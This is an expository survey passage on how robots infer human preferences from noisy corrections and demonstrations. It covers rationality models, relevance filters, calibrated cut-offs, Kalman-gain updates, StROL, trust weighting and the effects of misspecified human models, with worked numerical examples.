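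Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out strange planners either. Someone who pursues a reward well behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and acts to get as little of it as possible, and reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little complexity. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. To choose sensibly among explanations, a learner needs assumptions about people that it can't derive from behaviour alone. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption. It may still work well in practice, but demonstrations can't fully confirm it.

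Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, replace one part of that assumption. A single β implies that a person takes equal care over every feature, but someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may forget about the laptop. They give each feature its own coefficient:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + βₙθₙΦₙ(ξ))

If βᵢ is close to 0, every value of θᵢ predicts the same behaviour. Demonstrations alone therefore can't show whether the person didn't care about a feature or didn't attend to it.

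The robot looks for neglected features by checking how much each one varies between demonstrations. If four paths pass the laptop at 29, 30, 30 and 31 centimetres, the person was probably controlling the distance, whereas distances of 10, 25, 45 and 60 centimetres suggest that she wasn't. The robot uses simulated paths to estimate how much each feature would vary with and without the person's attention, and a language model to predict which features are likely to matter for the task. It then asks the person about features that seem important but neglected.

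This separates carelessness about one feature from carelessness in general, which a single β can't do. It does not find features missing from the designer's list of candidates. Correlated features could also cause errors. If every path that avoided the person's body also passed the laptop at a similar distance, the robot would infer that she had taught the laptop feature well.

A wrong diagnosis of which features a person taught well can also make the robot discard good estimates. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot keeps its estimates for features that seem well taught, discards those for features that seem neglected, and then asks the person to choose between pairs of paths. In simulation, this gave 13 percent more reward after five questions than a standard method that kept all the estimates. But when the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected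 one, it performed worse until the person's answers replaced the lost estimate. A study with 12 people also favoured the method, but the robot received the correct diagnosis every time, so the study did not measure the effect of such mistakes.

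## Setting the learning rate and the threshold for ignoring input

Even if a robot can estimate how much to trust each input, the designer has to choose the learning rate α, which sets how large a step the robot takes after each input, and how doubtful an input must be before the robot ignores it. A small learning rate averages out random errors but not consistent ones. To reduce consistent errors, the robot has to learn less from misleading inputs than from good ones.

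### A simple model of speed and error

As an illustration, take a robot with one weight whose true value is 1. A share p of inputs point to 1, and the rest point to −1, perhaps because of a side effect that always goes the same way. Each input y moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards y:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(y − θ̂)

The naive update behaves roughly like this, because a person's corrections shrink as the robot's path approaches the one she wants.

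The average input is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. With p = 0.8, the average is 0.6, so the estimate settles around 0.6 whatever the learning rate.

| α | Inputs to cover 90% of the distance to 0.6 | Average where it settles | Typical scatter around the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | 114 | 0.6 | 0.08 |

The estimate's scatter is the standard deviation of the inputs, 0.8, times √(α/(2 − α)). Cutting the learning rate α from 0.5 to 0.02 makes the estimate much steadier, but the robot needs almost thirty times as many inputs, and its estimate is still off by 0.4.

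Now suppose a filter accepts a share a of the good inputs and a share b of the misleading ones. Of all inputs, the robot learns from pa good ones and (1 − p)b misleading ones. The average accepted input, where the estimate settles, is

(pa − (1 − p)b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With the filter, the robot needs 1 / (pa + (1 − p)b) times as many inputs to cover the same fraction of the distance. If p = 0.8, a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, the accepted shares are pa = 0.56 and (1 − p)b = 0.02, so the estimate settles at (0.56 − 0.02) / (0.56 + 0.02) = 0.93.

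| Filter | Good inputs accepted | Misleading inputs accepted | Settles at | Inputs needed, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 1 |
| Lenient | 70% | 10% | 0.93 | 1.7 |
| Strict | 30% | 2% | 0.97 | 4.1 |

For a given p, the final value depends only on the ratio a/b, which is 7 for the lenient filter and 15 for the strict one. The strict filter lowers the error by 0.04 more than the lenient one, but the robot then needs 2.4 times as many inputs.

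These multiples describe how quickly each robot approaches its own final value. Someone who will correct a robot only a few times cares more about the weight it has reached by then. With α = 0.1 and a starting weight of 0, the averages are:

| Inputs so far | No filter | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

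The lenient filter does almost no harm, even at the start, because the misleading inputs it removes would have cancelled some of the good ones. The strict filter overtakes the lenient one only after about 130 inputs, far more than most people would give a robot arm.

A filter also allows a larger learning rate. With the lenient filter and α = 0.17, the robot covers distance as quickly as an unfiltered robot with α = 0.1, but its scatter is 0.11 instead of 0.18 because the inputs it accepts mostly agree.

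The same formula applies to a robot that scales its updates, as in the relevance method, instead of rejecting inputs. Then a is the average fraction of a full step that the robot takes after a good input, and b is the average fraction after a misleading one.

This works only if the filter can tell the two kinds of input apart. If a = b, the estimate still settles at 0.6, but more slowly. A filter can even give the estimate the wrong sign. Suppose the robot accepts only 5 percent of a person's sincere pushes because they are clumsy, but 30 percent of her misleading ones because they are efficient. The estimate then settles at −0.2, although four fifths of her inputs pointed to 1.

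### Deriving the cut-off from costs

Let q be the probability that an input is relevant. Learning from a relevant input brings some benefit, and learning from an irrelevant one does some harm. Learning is worthwhile on average if q × benefit exceeds (1 − q) × harm, which gives the cut-off

q > harm / (harm + benefit)

This applies a general principle from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same cut-off in terms of false positives and false negatives. Here, a false positive means learning from an irrelevant input, and a false negative means ignoring a relevant one.

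If the harm is four times the benefit, the cut-off is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the two are equal, it is 0.5, and if the harm is a quarter of the benefit, it is 0.2. In the earlier example of the relevance method, three pushes had probabilities of 95, 47 and 2 percent. A robot with a cut-off of 0.8 or 0.5 would learn only from the 95 percent push, and one with a cut-off of 0.2 would also learn from the 47 percent push.

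A designer can measure harm and benefit as changes in regret, plus the effort of repeating or undoing a correction. Both may vary between inputs, and so may the cut-off. For example, a robot can reasonably require less evidence to learn to carry hot coffee farther from people than to carry it closer, because a mistake in the first case wastes a little time, while a mistake in the second may burn someone. The benefit of learning from one push is also small if the person can push again and the robot learns from the next push.

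In the simple model, the strict filter is best only when a misleading input does much more harm than a good input does good. Out of 100 inputs, 80 are good and 20 are misleading. With no filter, the robot learns from all of them. The lenient filter blocks 24 good inputs and lets through 2 misleading ones, while the strict filter blocks 56 good inputs and lets through 0.4 misleading ones on average. Learning from everything is best if one misleading input does less than about 1.3 times as much harm as one good input does good. The lenient filter is best from there up to 20 times, and the strict filter from 20 to 60 times. Above 60, the robot should ignore all input.

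A cut-off forces the robot to take a full step or none. Suppose the weight should move by 1 if the input is relevant and by 0 if not, and that costs grow with the square of the error. The expected cost of moving by s is then q × benefit × (1 − s)² + (1 − q) × harm × s², which is lowest at

s = q × benefit / (q × benefit + (1 − q) × harm)

For the 47 percent push, the best step is 0.47 if harm and benefit are equal and 0.18 if harm is four times as large. The cut-off falls where s is one half, so applying it amounts to rounding s to 0 or 1. Scaled steps are therefore better when small mistakes do little damage. A hard cut-off makes more sense when every change causes the same disruption however small it is, such as a pause to replan or a surprise for the person.

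### Calibrating the cut-off on labelled interactions

The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the pushes given an 80 percent probability of being relevant are relevant. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) surveys ways to check and correct calibration. Applied to a robot, its advice suggests the following procedure.

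1. Record and label pushes, as for the relevance method.
2. Fit the model of relevance on some of these people and keep the rest for checking. Splitting the data by person shows how the model copes with new users.
3. Group the held-out pushes by predicted probability and compare each prediction with the share that were relevant.
4. If the predictions are off, fit a curve that maps them to the observed shares.
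5. Adjust for how common relevant pushes will be in actual use, and set the cut-off from the costs.

For step 3, the survey reproduces a set of weather forecasts from 1920. It rained on 8 of the 15 days (53 percent) when the forecast chance of rain was in the forties, so those forecasts were slightly too low. Groups need to be narrow enough to reveal such errors but still contain enough cases to measure them. With 20 pushes in a group and a true share of 80 percent, the observed share could easily fall between 62 and 98 percent. That range could be wider still because pushes from the same person are not independent.

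The right curve in step 4 depends on the kind of error. An S-shaped logistic curve works well for predictions that are too close to 50 percent, but fits poorly when they are too extreme and makes them worse if they were already calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend a more flexible family based on beta distributions, which can correct both errors and leave calibrated predictions unchanged.

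For step 5, let r be the number of relevant pushes per irrelevant one in the recordings, and r′ the same ratio in use. The new cut-off c satisfies

c / (1 − c) = (harm / benefit) × (r / r′)

If the recordings contained equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant pushes, but relevant ones are four times as common in a home, the cut-off is 0.2 when the harm and the benefit are equal. If the harm is four times the benefit, the two adjustments cancel and the cut-off is 0.5.

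A designer can also skip the curve fitting, try every cut-off on the held-out pushes and keep the one with the lowest total cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes this method, which does not need calibrated probabilities. But the designer has to repeat the search whenever the costs or the mix of inputs change, whereas with calibrated probabilities they only need a new cut-off.

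### Letting the robot's uncertainty set the step

A robot with a fixed learning rate α uses the same rate for the first correction and the tenth, and for weights it knows well and weights it has never learned. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) replaces α with a gain K that the robot computes from its uncertainty. The paper uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Here, the hidden quantity is the person's weights, and the measurements are the feature totals of the paths she corrects.

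The method assumes that her preferences may drift a little between corrections, with variance M, because people don't always know exactly what they want. It also assumes that each correction contains random noise with variance N. The robot keeps V, the variance of its estimate, and works out H, which is how much the features of the best path change when the weight changes. For a single weight,

K = H(V + M) / (H²(V + M) + N)

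θ̂ ← θ̂ + KΔΦ

V ← (1 − KH)(V + M)

A robot that is unsure of the weight (large V) takes large steps, and one that expects clumsy corrections (large N) takes small ones. For example, let H = 1, M = 0 and V = 1 at the start. The estimate starts at 0, the true weight is 1, and each correction happens to show exactly the remaining difference.

| Correction | Gain with N = 0.25 | Weight | Gain with N = 4 | Weight |
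|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Without drift, the gain keeps falling towards zero, and the robot eventually stops learning. With M = 0.05, the gain levels off at 0.36 for the low noise and 0.11 for the high noise, so the robot can keep learning when the person's preferences change. A constant learning rate is therefore a sensible choice if preferences drift at a steady pace.

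With several features, K becomes a matrix, and each weight gets its own step. In the earlier example, a downward push that also tilted the cup had ΔΦ = (0.4, −0.2). Suppose the robot is unsure of the weight on closeness to the table (V = 1) but nearly certain of the weight on keeping the cup upright (V = 0.01), that N = 0.25, and that each weight affects only its own feature. The weight on closeness then rises by 0.32, while the weight on uprightness falls by only 0.008, compared with 0.10 under the naive update with α = 0.5. The filter therefore limits changes to weights the robot is confident about, without needing to identify which feature the person meant to correct, but it is also slow to correct a weight if the robot was confident and wrong at the start.

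The formula for V does not contain ΔΦ, so in this example the robot becomes more certain by the same amount whether the corrections agree or contradict one another. Applying the method to the simple model, with V = 1, N = 1 and no drift, gives a weight of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.10 after 100 inputs, 80 of which point to 1. The true weight is four standard deviations away. Bobu and colleagues make the related objection that the method still assumes that what the person wants lies in the hypothesis space. A Kalman gain is a good way to set the learning rate, but the robot still needs a filter for irrelevant input.

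Losey and O'Malley use this property of V. Because the robot can compute its future uncertainty before anyone corrects it, it can choose a starting position or virtual environment from which it expects to learn the most. If a laptop is far from the robot's path, for instance, small corrections don't change the laptop's feature total, so the robot learns nothing about that feature.

A simulation compared the methods on a robot that had to learn two weights, one for passing over a laptop and one for crossing a table, in 48 possible environments. The robot without a Kalman filter used a learning rate α equal to the average gain of the robot with one, so both took steps of similar size overall, but the Kalman filter could divide each step between the weights. The robot with the filter learned faster and with less regret. Choosing the environments helped most when the robot already knew one weight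 well but not the other.

The test had no human participants, and the simulated person broke the assumption of random noise by always moving only the point on the path with the largest error. She moved it towards the path she wanted, so the test covers partial corrections but not misleading ones.

*BEE* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. It weights each dimension of a human correction by how reliable human corrections tend to be in that dimension. In tests that included plugging in a phone charger and hanging up snacks, BEE had the highest success rate on every task and needed the fewest human interventions overall. The tests measured the whole system, so they don't show how much the weighting helped.

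### Planning around uncertain weights

Uncertainty can also affect what the robot does after the corrections stop. Losey and O'Malley's risk-averse robot considers its best estimate together with versions in which the weights are one standard deviation higher or lower, which gives 2k + 1 candidates for k weights. It then looks for the path whose worst reward across the candidates is highest.

Suppose the robot gives passing near the laptop a weight of −1 ± 0.1 and crossing the table a weight of 0.2 ± 0.6. One path crosses the table, with feature totals of 0.1 for the laptop and 0.8 for the table. Another goes around the table, with totals of 0.2 and 0.

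| Path | Reward at the best estimate | Worst reward across the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Across the table | 0.06 | −0.42 |
| Around the table | −0.20 | −0.22 |

A robot that used only its best estimate would cross the table, but the risk-averse robot goes around. If the uncertainty about the table were only 0.1, the worst reward for crossing would be −0.02, and both robots would cross.

Searching for such a path is hard for a real robot arm, so Losey and O'Malley reverse the order. The robot finds the highest reward it could achieve under each candidate, picks the candidate for which that reward is lowest, and plans as if that candidate were true. In the example, this leads to the same path. In general, however, it guards against only one pessimistic candidate, and the chosen path might earn an even lower reward under another.

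This kind of caution reduces the totals of uncertain features, which is safe only if a lower total is safer. If the feature were distance from the laptop, with a weight of 0.5 ± 0.6, the worst candidate weight would be −0.1. Planning for that weight would bring the coffee closer to the laptop.

### Changing the rule so that more inputs help

A robot can sometimes undo a consistent error instead of discarding the input, provided that the designer can describe the error in advance. This is the approach of Mehta and colleagues in StROL. They start by asking which inputs bring the estimate closer to the truth. Write e for the true weights minus the current estimate, and αg for the step that the learning rule takes after an input. The step reduces the error if

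α²‖g‖² − 2α(e·g) < 0

With one weight, the step must therefore go in the right direction and be less than twice as long as the remaining error. If the true weight is 1 and the estimate is 0.5, any step between 0 and 1 helps. Once the estimate reaches 0.9, only steps between 0 and 0.2 help. A push that is slightly too hard can improve the estimate early on but worsen it later, and the estimate may swing back and forth across the value the person wants.

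Mehta and colleagues call the set of inputs that satisfy this condition the basin of attraction. A single input from this set improves the estimate, but the estimate converges only if later inputs keep improving it.

To enlarge the basin, StROL adds a learned correction ĝ to the original rule:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(g + ĝ)

A small neural network computes ĝ. To train it, the designer supplies a prior describing the preferences people are likely to have and a model of how they err. The program draws true weights from the prior, computes the input that would best teach those weights, and adds noise and bias to that input. It then trains the network to make the left side of the condition, with g + ĝ in place of g, as negative as possible.

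Adding ‖e‖², which the network cannot change, turns this quantity into ‖α(g + ĝ) − e‖². The network therefore learns to move the estimate straight toward the true weights. If people with different preferences could give the same push, the best it can do is move the estimate toward the average of their preferences, weighted by how probable each one is under the designer's assumptions. StROL is in effect a fast approximation to Bayesian inference, and its accuracy depends on the same assumptions. In the experiments, ĝ could not be larger than g, so the network could cancel a step or double it but never reverse it.

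*StROL RAL* contains the code and results published by VT-Collab, the Virginia Tech laboratory that developed the method. It gives the average regret for 100 simulated people who corrected a robot arm near a cup and a plate. Noise and bias are percentages of the largest possible action.

| Simulated people | Naive update | One feature at a time | Relevance method | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training (25% noise) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
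| No noise or bias | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 50% noise, 50% bias | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Preferences the prior did not predict | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The two older cautious rules clearly beat the naive update only when people made large errors. StROL did best in the first three rows, but its lead in the last row was not statistically significant. In a test with 250 simulated drivers, StROL's average error was 0.31 when the drivers behaved as in training, compared with 0.51 to 0.59 for the other three rules. With 50 percent noise and bias, that advantage disappeared: StROL's error was 1.09, and the other rules' errors ranged from 1.08 to 1.18.

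Another simulation tested StROL without a useful prior. StROL was trained on people with a consistent bias of 25 percent, then tested on people with the same bias plus noise. It had lower regret than every other method. This supports the idea that a robot can correct a consistent error if it has been trained to expect that error, although few designers will know their users' biases this well.

In the study with 12 people described earlier, average regret was 4.90 with one-at-a-time learning, 2.42 with the relevance method and 1.03 with StROL. People spent 2.50, 2.22 and 1.38 seconds correcting the robot, respectively. The averages combine all three tasks, including the one whose preferences were not in the prior, but Mehta and colleagues report that StROL's regret was consistently low across participants and tasks.

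The designer still has to decide how strong the learned correction may be. A correction that is too weak has little effect, while one that is too strong pulls every lesson towards the preferences in the prior, so a person who wants something else can't teach the robot. Removing the original rule altogether made the simulated arm perform very badly, with a regret of 3.69 under the training conditions. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate a person's skill during the interaction and rely more on the original rule for skilled teachers.

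### When nobody can label the inputs

The relevance method needs labelled pushes, and StROL needs a model of human error. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, study a learner that has neither and is never shown which feedback was reliable. They argue that the learning process can provide evidence of reliability, since reliable feedback should lead to coherent changes.

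In the framework, a monitor records how the learner changes, a trust estimator turns those records into a weight w between 0 and 1, and a regulator multiplies each update by w. In the reinforcement-learning version, the monitor tracks how much the agent's behaviour changes between updates, how consistently it prefers the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. The estimator sorts experiences into a stable and an unstable group, and w is the probability that an experience belongs to the stable one.

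Zhang and colleagues recommend scaling updates rather than rejecting experiences, because a robot that discards input after an early misjudgement can't recover it. They also recommend updating trust more slowly than the learner. When they updated trust too often, it fluctuated with short-term changes, and when they updated it too rarely, it didn't reflect real changes in reliability.

One test of this used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and replaced its reward with a random value 30 percent of the time. The average score over five runs rose from 805 to 854. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of over 100), although the worst case improved from 383 to 634. When the corruption occurred only in certain states, the score rose much more, from 1,054 to 1,914.

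The trust weight also fell when the researchers corrupted the rewards, and it recovered afterwards. It remained moderate or high when they only added unbiased noise. A learning rate alone can't distinguish these two cases. Trust was also low while the researchers reversed the rewards during the first 30 percent of training. But a new learner changes quickly in that period anyway, so the low trust may partly reflect how little training it had received.

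Consistent but wrong feedback may be harder to detect, because it can produce a very coherent learner. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier for 6,000 steps with some labels swapped, such as 3 for 8, and then for 14,000 steps with correct labels. The classifier became confident during the misleading phase, and its confidence stayed high while its accuracy recovered to about 98 percent. They take this as a sign of lasting damage to its beliefs, but a classifier that had learned the digits well would also be confident. They also found that confidence could distinguish the misleading phase from the clean one fairly well. This may only reflect the order of the phases, since the misleading phase always came first and confidence usually rises during training whatever the labels.

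Slow trust creates a difficulty of its own, which a model by Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap*, helps to quantify. One process in the model follows feedback quickly, and another follows the truth more slowly. After a change of size Δ, the gap between them at time t is

Δ(exp(−α_slow t) − exp(−α_fast t))

The gap peaks at 25 percent of Δ if the fast process is twice as fast as the slow one, and at 70 percent if it is ten times as fast. A robot that learns much faster than it revises its trust can therefore learn most of an error from bad input before it starts to distrust that input.

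People show a temporary gap of this kind. Schonfeld and Wisnia analysed 292 people who chose repeatedly between two options while the better option occasionally switched. After a switch, their choices followed the feedback more closely than the truth, but the gap closed within 15 to 20 trials. In ordinary neural networks trained with 40 percent of the labels wrong, the gap kept growing as the networks memorised the errors.

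Neither paper tested a robot that learns from human corrections. Zhang and colleagues' agents trained for 300,000 steps and re-estimated trust every 1,000, but a person may correct a robot arm only five times. With so few corrections, the robot has almost no learning history to judge, so the designer must rely on evidence from other people's corrections or from each push.

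## When the assumed model of human error is wrong

A designer rarely knows how reliable people's input is, so the chosen β is likely to be too high or too low. In the earlier example, a person chooses between two paths, one better by one unit of reward, and the robot starts out evenly split about which she prefers. Suppose she follows her preferences 73 percent of the time (β = 1), but the robot assumes β = 5. When she picks the low path, the robot's belief that she prefers it jumps to e⁵/(e⁵ + 1) = 99.3 percent. It should be 73 percent, so 27 times in 100 the robot is almost certain of the wrong answer. Further choices correct this only slowly. The majority of her choices is still wrong 18 percent of the time after three choices and 5 percent of the time after eleven. Whenever the majority is wrong, the robot is at least 99.3 percent sure of the wrong answer.

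The opposite error occurs when she is very reliable (β = 5) but the robot assumes β = 1. After her first choice, the robot should be 99.3 percent confident but is only 73 percent confident. It needs five choices that agree to reach 99.3 percent.

If the robot had to pick a path, β would make no difference here, because any positive β favours the path she has chosen more often. β matters when the robot can also wait or play safe. Suppose acting on a correct guess earns 1, acting on a wrong one loses 5, and waiting earns 0. After one choice, the overconfident robot acts and loses 0.61 on average. The underconfident robot waits and misses an average gain of 0.96, though it will usually act after her second choice. If a mistake loses 20 instead, the overconfident robot's average loss grows to 4.65, while the gain the underconfident robot misses at each choice falls to 0.86. Assuming too little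 reliability is therefore the better error when mistakes cause large losses and more input is coming, but not in every case.

### Overestimating and underestimating reliability

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested both errors in simulated grid worlds where the reward depends on the colours of the cells. The learner received five demonstrations, five comparisons or five emergency stops, where a person chooses when the robot should halt. One version always assumed β = 1, and another estimated β from 20 earlier inputs about rewards it already knew. When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 led to clearly higher regret, while using the estimated β worked about as well as using the true one. When the people were more reliable than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 did much less harm.

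Their explanation is that overestimating β magnifies mistakes. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by d under her true reward, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βd) under that reward. For d = 1, that limit is 37 percent at β = 1 but 0.7 percent at β = 5, so a single mistake can almost rule out the true reward.

Ghosal and colleagues also argue that underestimating β is harmless when the person never makes mistakes, because the true reward then fits the choices at least as well as any other hypothesis, whatever the value of β. But their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim is not true in general when the denominator is included. If the chosen path scores 0.5 higher than the alternative under the true reward and 1 higher under another hypothesis, the other hypothesis fits the choice better at every positive, finite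 β. Underestimating β can therefore still do harm, though the simulations suggest that the harm is usually small.

Underestimating β can also lead the robot to ask worse questions. Ghosal and colleagues found that, even with the same β for both, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are unreliable and less informative when they are reliable. A very noisy demonstrator may show almost any path, and most paths reveal little about the reward, whereas the robot can choose a comparison in which either answer is useful. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. Assuming a β of 1 for all three made the robot undervalue comparisons, and using the right values to select questions made a large difference to what it learned.

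The results of a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations using a deliberately slippery control, matched the simulations. Estimating β helped with demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The study was too small to show how large these benefits would be in other settings.

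### Options the person never had

Even with the right β, a robot can misjudge a demonstration by comparing it with paths the person could not have produced. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. She wants to keep the cup upright, but even her best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes she could have spilled less, it infers that she wanted to spill the coffee.

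To put numbers on this, suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that she wants to spill as little as possible or as much as possible. Going from no spill to a full spill is worth one unit of reward either way, and β = 5. If the robot thinks she could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, her demonstration counts heavily against her:

| Spills the robot thinks she could choose from | Belief that she wants the cup upright, after one demonstration | After five |
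|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 8% | below 0.001% |
| 75 or 100%, as in reality | 78% | 99.8% |
| 75% only | 50% | 50% |

The first and last rows match the worst cases that Jonnavittula and Losey derive. If a person always picks the best option available to her, a robot that assumes she had more options than she did can become certain of the wrong reward. If the robot assumes she had fewer, it may learn nothing, but it never rules out the true reward, because her choice is still the best in any smaller set of her options that includes it.

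The robot can't rely on demonstrations to reveal all of a person's options, because people rarely demonstrate bad ones. If two options differ by one unit of reward and β = 5, the chance of seeing the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 percent. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives from each demonstration by adding small errors to the path, removing some of the joystick commands or holding the commands steadier. They assume little more than that the person could have produced these similar or simpler paths.

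Ten students tested the method by steering a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick. In one task, moving the cup sideways also tilted it. In another, they could not rotate the gripper to get around an obstacle. In a third, the researchers added noise to the arm's motion. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. The method estimated the true weights more accurately, and with lower regret, than one that assumed people could demonstrate any path. It also beat a method that used only the small errors as alternatives.

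In all three tasks, however, people wanted to do better than they could, as the method assumes. If someone can hold the cup level but pours out three quarters on purpose, a robot that considers only the 75 and 100 percent options will still assign a 78 percent probability to her wanting the cup upright. The proof doesn't cover this case, because neither of the robot's two hypotheses describes what she wants.

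### Reading a demonstration as a lesson

People who know that a robot is learning from them may exaggerate their behavior to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a literal person, who does the task well, with a pedagogic one, who picks actions that will teach the robot. In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal person walks on the grass and the pavement equally often, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass.

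Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the grass is off limits, and then sees a woman use the pavement. If the robot reads her literally, it becomes 67 percent sure that the grass is off limits. If it reads her as a teacher, it becomes completely sure. If she was only walking to her destination, the robot that read her as a teacher has learned far too much from an arbitrary choice.

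Milli and Dragan prove a ranking for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff:

teacher with pedagogic robot ≥ teacher with literal robot ≥ literal person with literal robot ≥ literal person with pedagogic robot

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. The literal robot therefore has the better worst case. The ranking doesn't show that the literal robot is better on average, since a pedagogic robot may gain more from teachers than it loses with everyone else.

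The practical test used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids with coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or cost two points, giving eight possible rewards. Half of the design asked people only to score well, and the other half told them that another person would learn from their path. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant.

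One reason is that people differ. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 percent of the people trying to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, and Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to other, unidentified differences between real people and the model.

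Giving the pedagogic robot a mixed model, which predicted people's actions much better, did not improve its inferences. A model that predicts behaviour better can even be worse at inferring its causes. In a nine-observation example from the paper, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but gives the correct hidden causes a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other. A designer who picks the model that best predicts people's pushes may therefore not get the one that best infers what they want.

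### When a wrong noise level only rescales the reward

With enough data, some errors in β are harmless. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an expert whose behaviour maximises the average of

Σ [r(s, a) − (1/β) log π(a | s)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes it. The second term rewards varied behaviour, so a low β produces a noisy expert. Multiplying the objective by β gives Σ [βr − log π] without changing which behaviour is best, so only the product βr matters, as in the choice formula. A learner that assumes β̂ instead of β can therefore fit the expert's behaviour perfectly with the reward (β/β̂)r, which gives the same ranking as r.

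In the two-path example, a robot that assumes β = 5 and watches someone pick the better path 73 percent of the time will eventually learn which path is better, but it will estimate the difference as 0.2 instead of 1. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that with unlimited data, a wrong β leaves the ranking of all possible policies unchanged, and that this is guaranteed for no other error in the Boltzmann model.

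Rescaling the reward absorbs the error only under strict conditions. The robot needs enough input to measure how often people choose each option, and a handful of corrections is too few. It must also be free to shrink or stretch the reward, which a robot that restricts its weights to length one, like Bobu and colleagues', cannot do. Finally, nothing else may depend on the reward's scale. If the better path would gain the person 1 but use energy worth 0.5, a robot that values the path at only 0.2 will not take it.

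Finally, the noise must be the same everywhere. If β is 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, but the robot assumes 1 for both, the demonstrations imply a reward a tenth of the true size and the comparisons imply one ten times the true size, so no single reward fits both. The result doesn't conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' experiments because those used either very little data or several kinds of feedback.

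Villin and colleagues' guarantees assume that the learner knows β. They extend these guarantees to experts who depart from the model, for example because the assumed β is wrong, but with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is.

### How far a small modelling error can spread

Errors other than a wrong β are harder to bound. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny difference between a person and the robot's model of them can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. For any set of recorded actions in a task with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, yet the squared error in the reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible. This person's behaviour differs from the model only at the recorded actions.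 Each of these is a single point on a continuous scale, so the change has almost no effect on any overall measure of difference, but the robot learns only from those actions.

Real people do not arrange their quirks around a robot's dataset, so Hong and colleagues also look for conditions that rule this out. If the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c, then

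average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person and the model, averaged over the states she visits. Better models then guarantee better rewards, though a fourfold reduction in D only halves the guaranteed distance between θ̂ and θ. The condition means roughly that someone who has come to prefer chocolate to vanilla won't switch back when chocolate becomes even better. It sounds harmless, but the paper gives a simple navigation problem that breaks it.

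The bound can also be too loose to help. For someone who undervalues the future, Hong and colleagues bound D with a formula that depends on her discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 for the person and 0.99 for the model, the formula allows D to be as large as 800.

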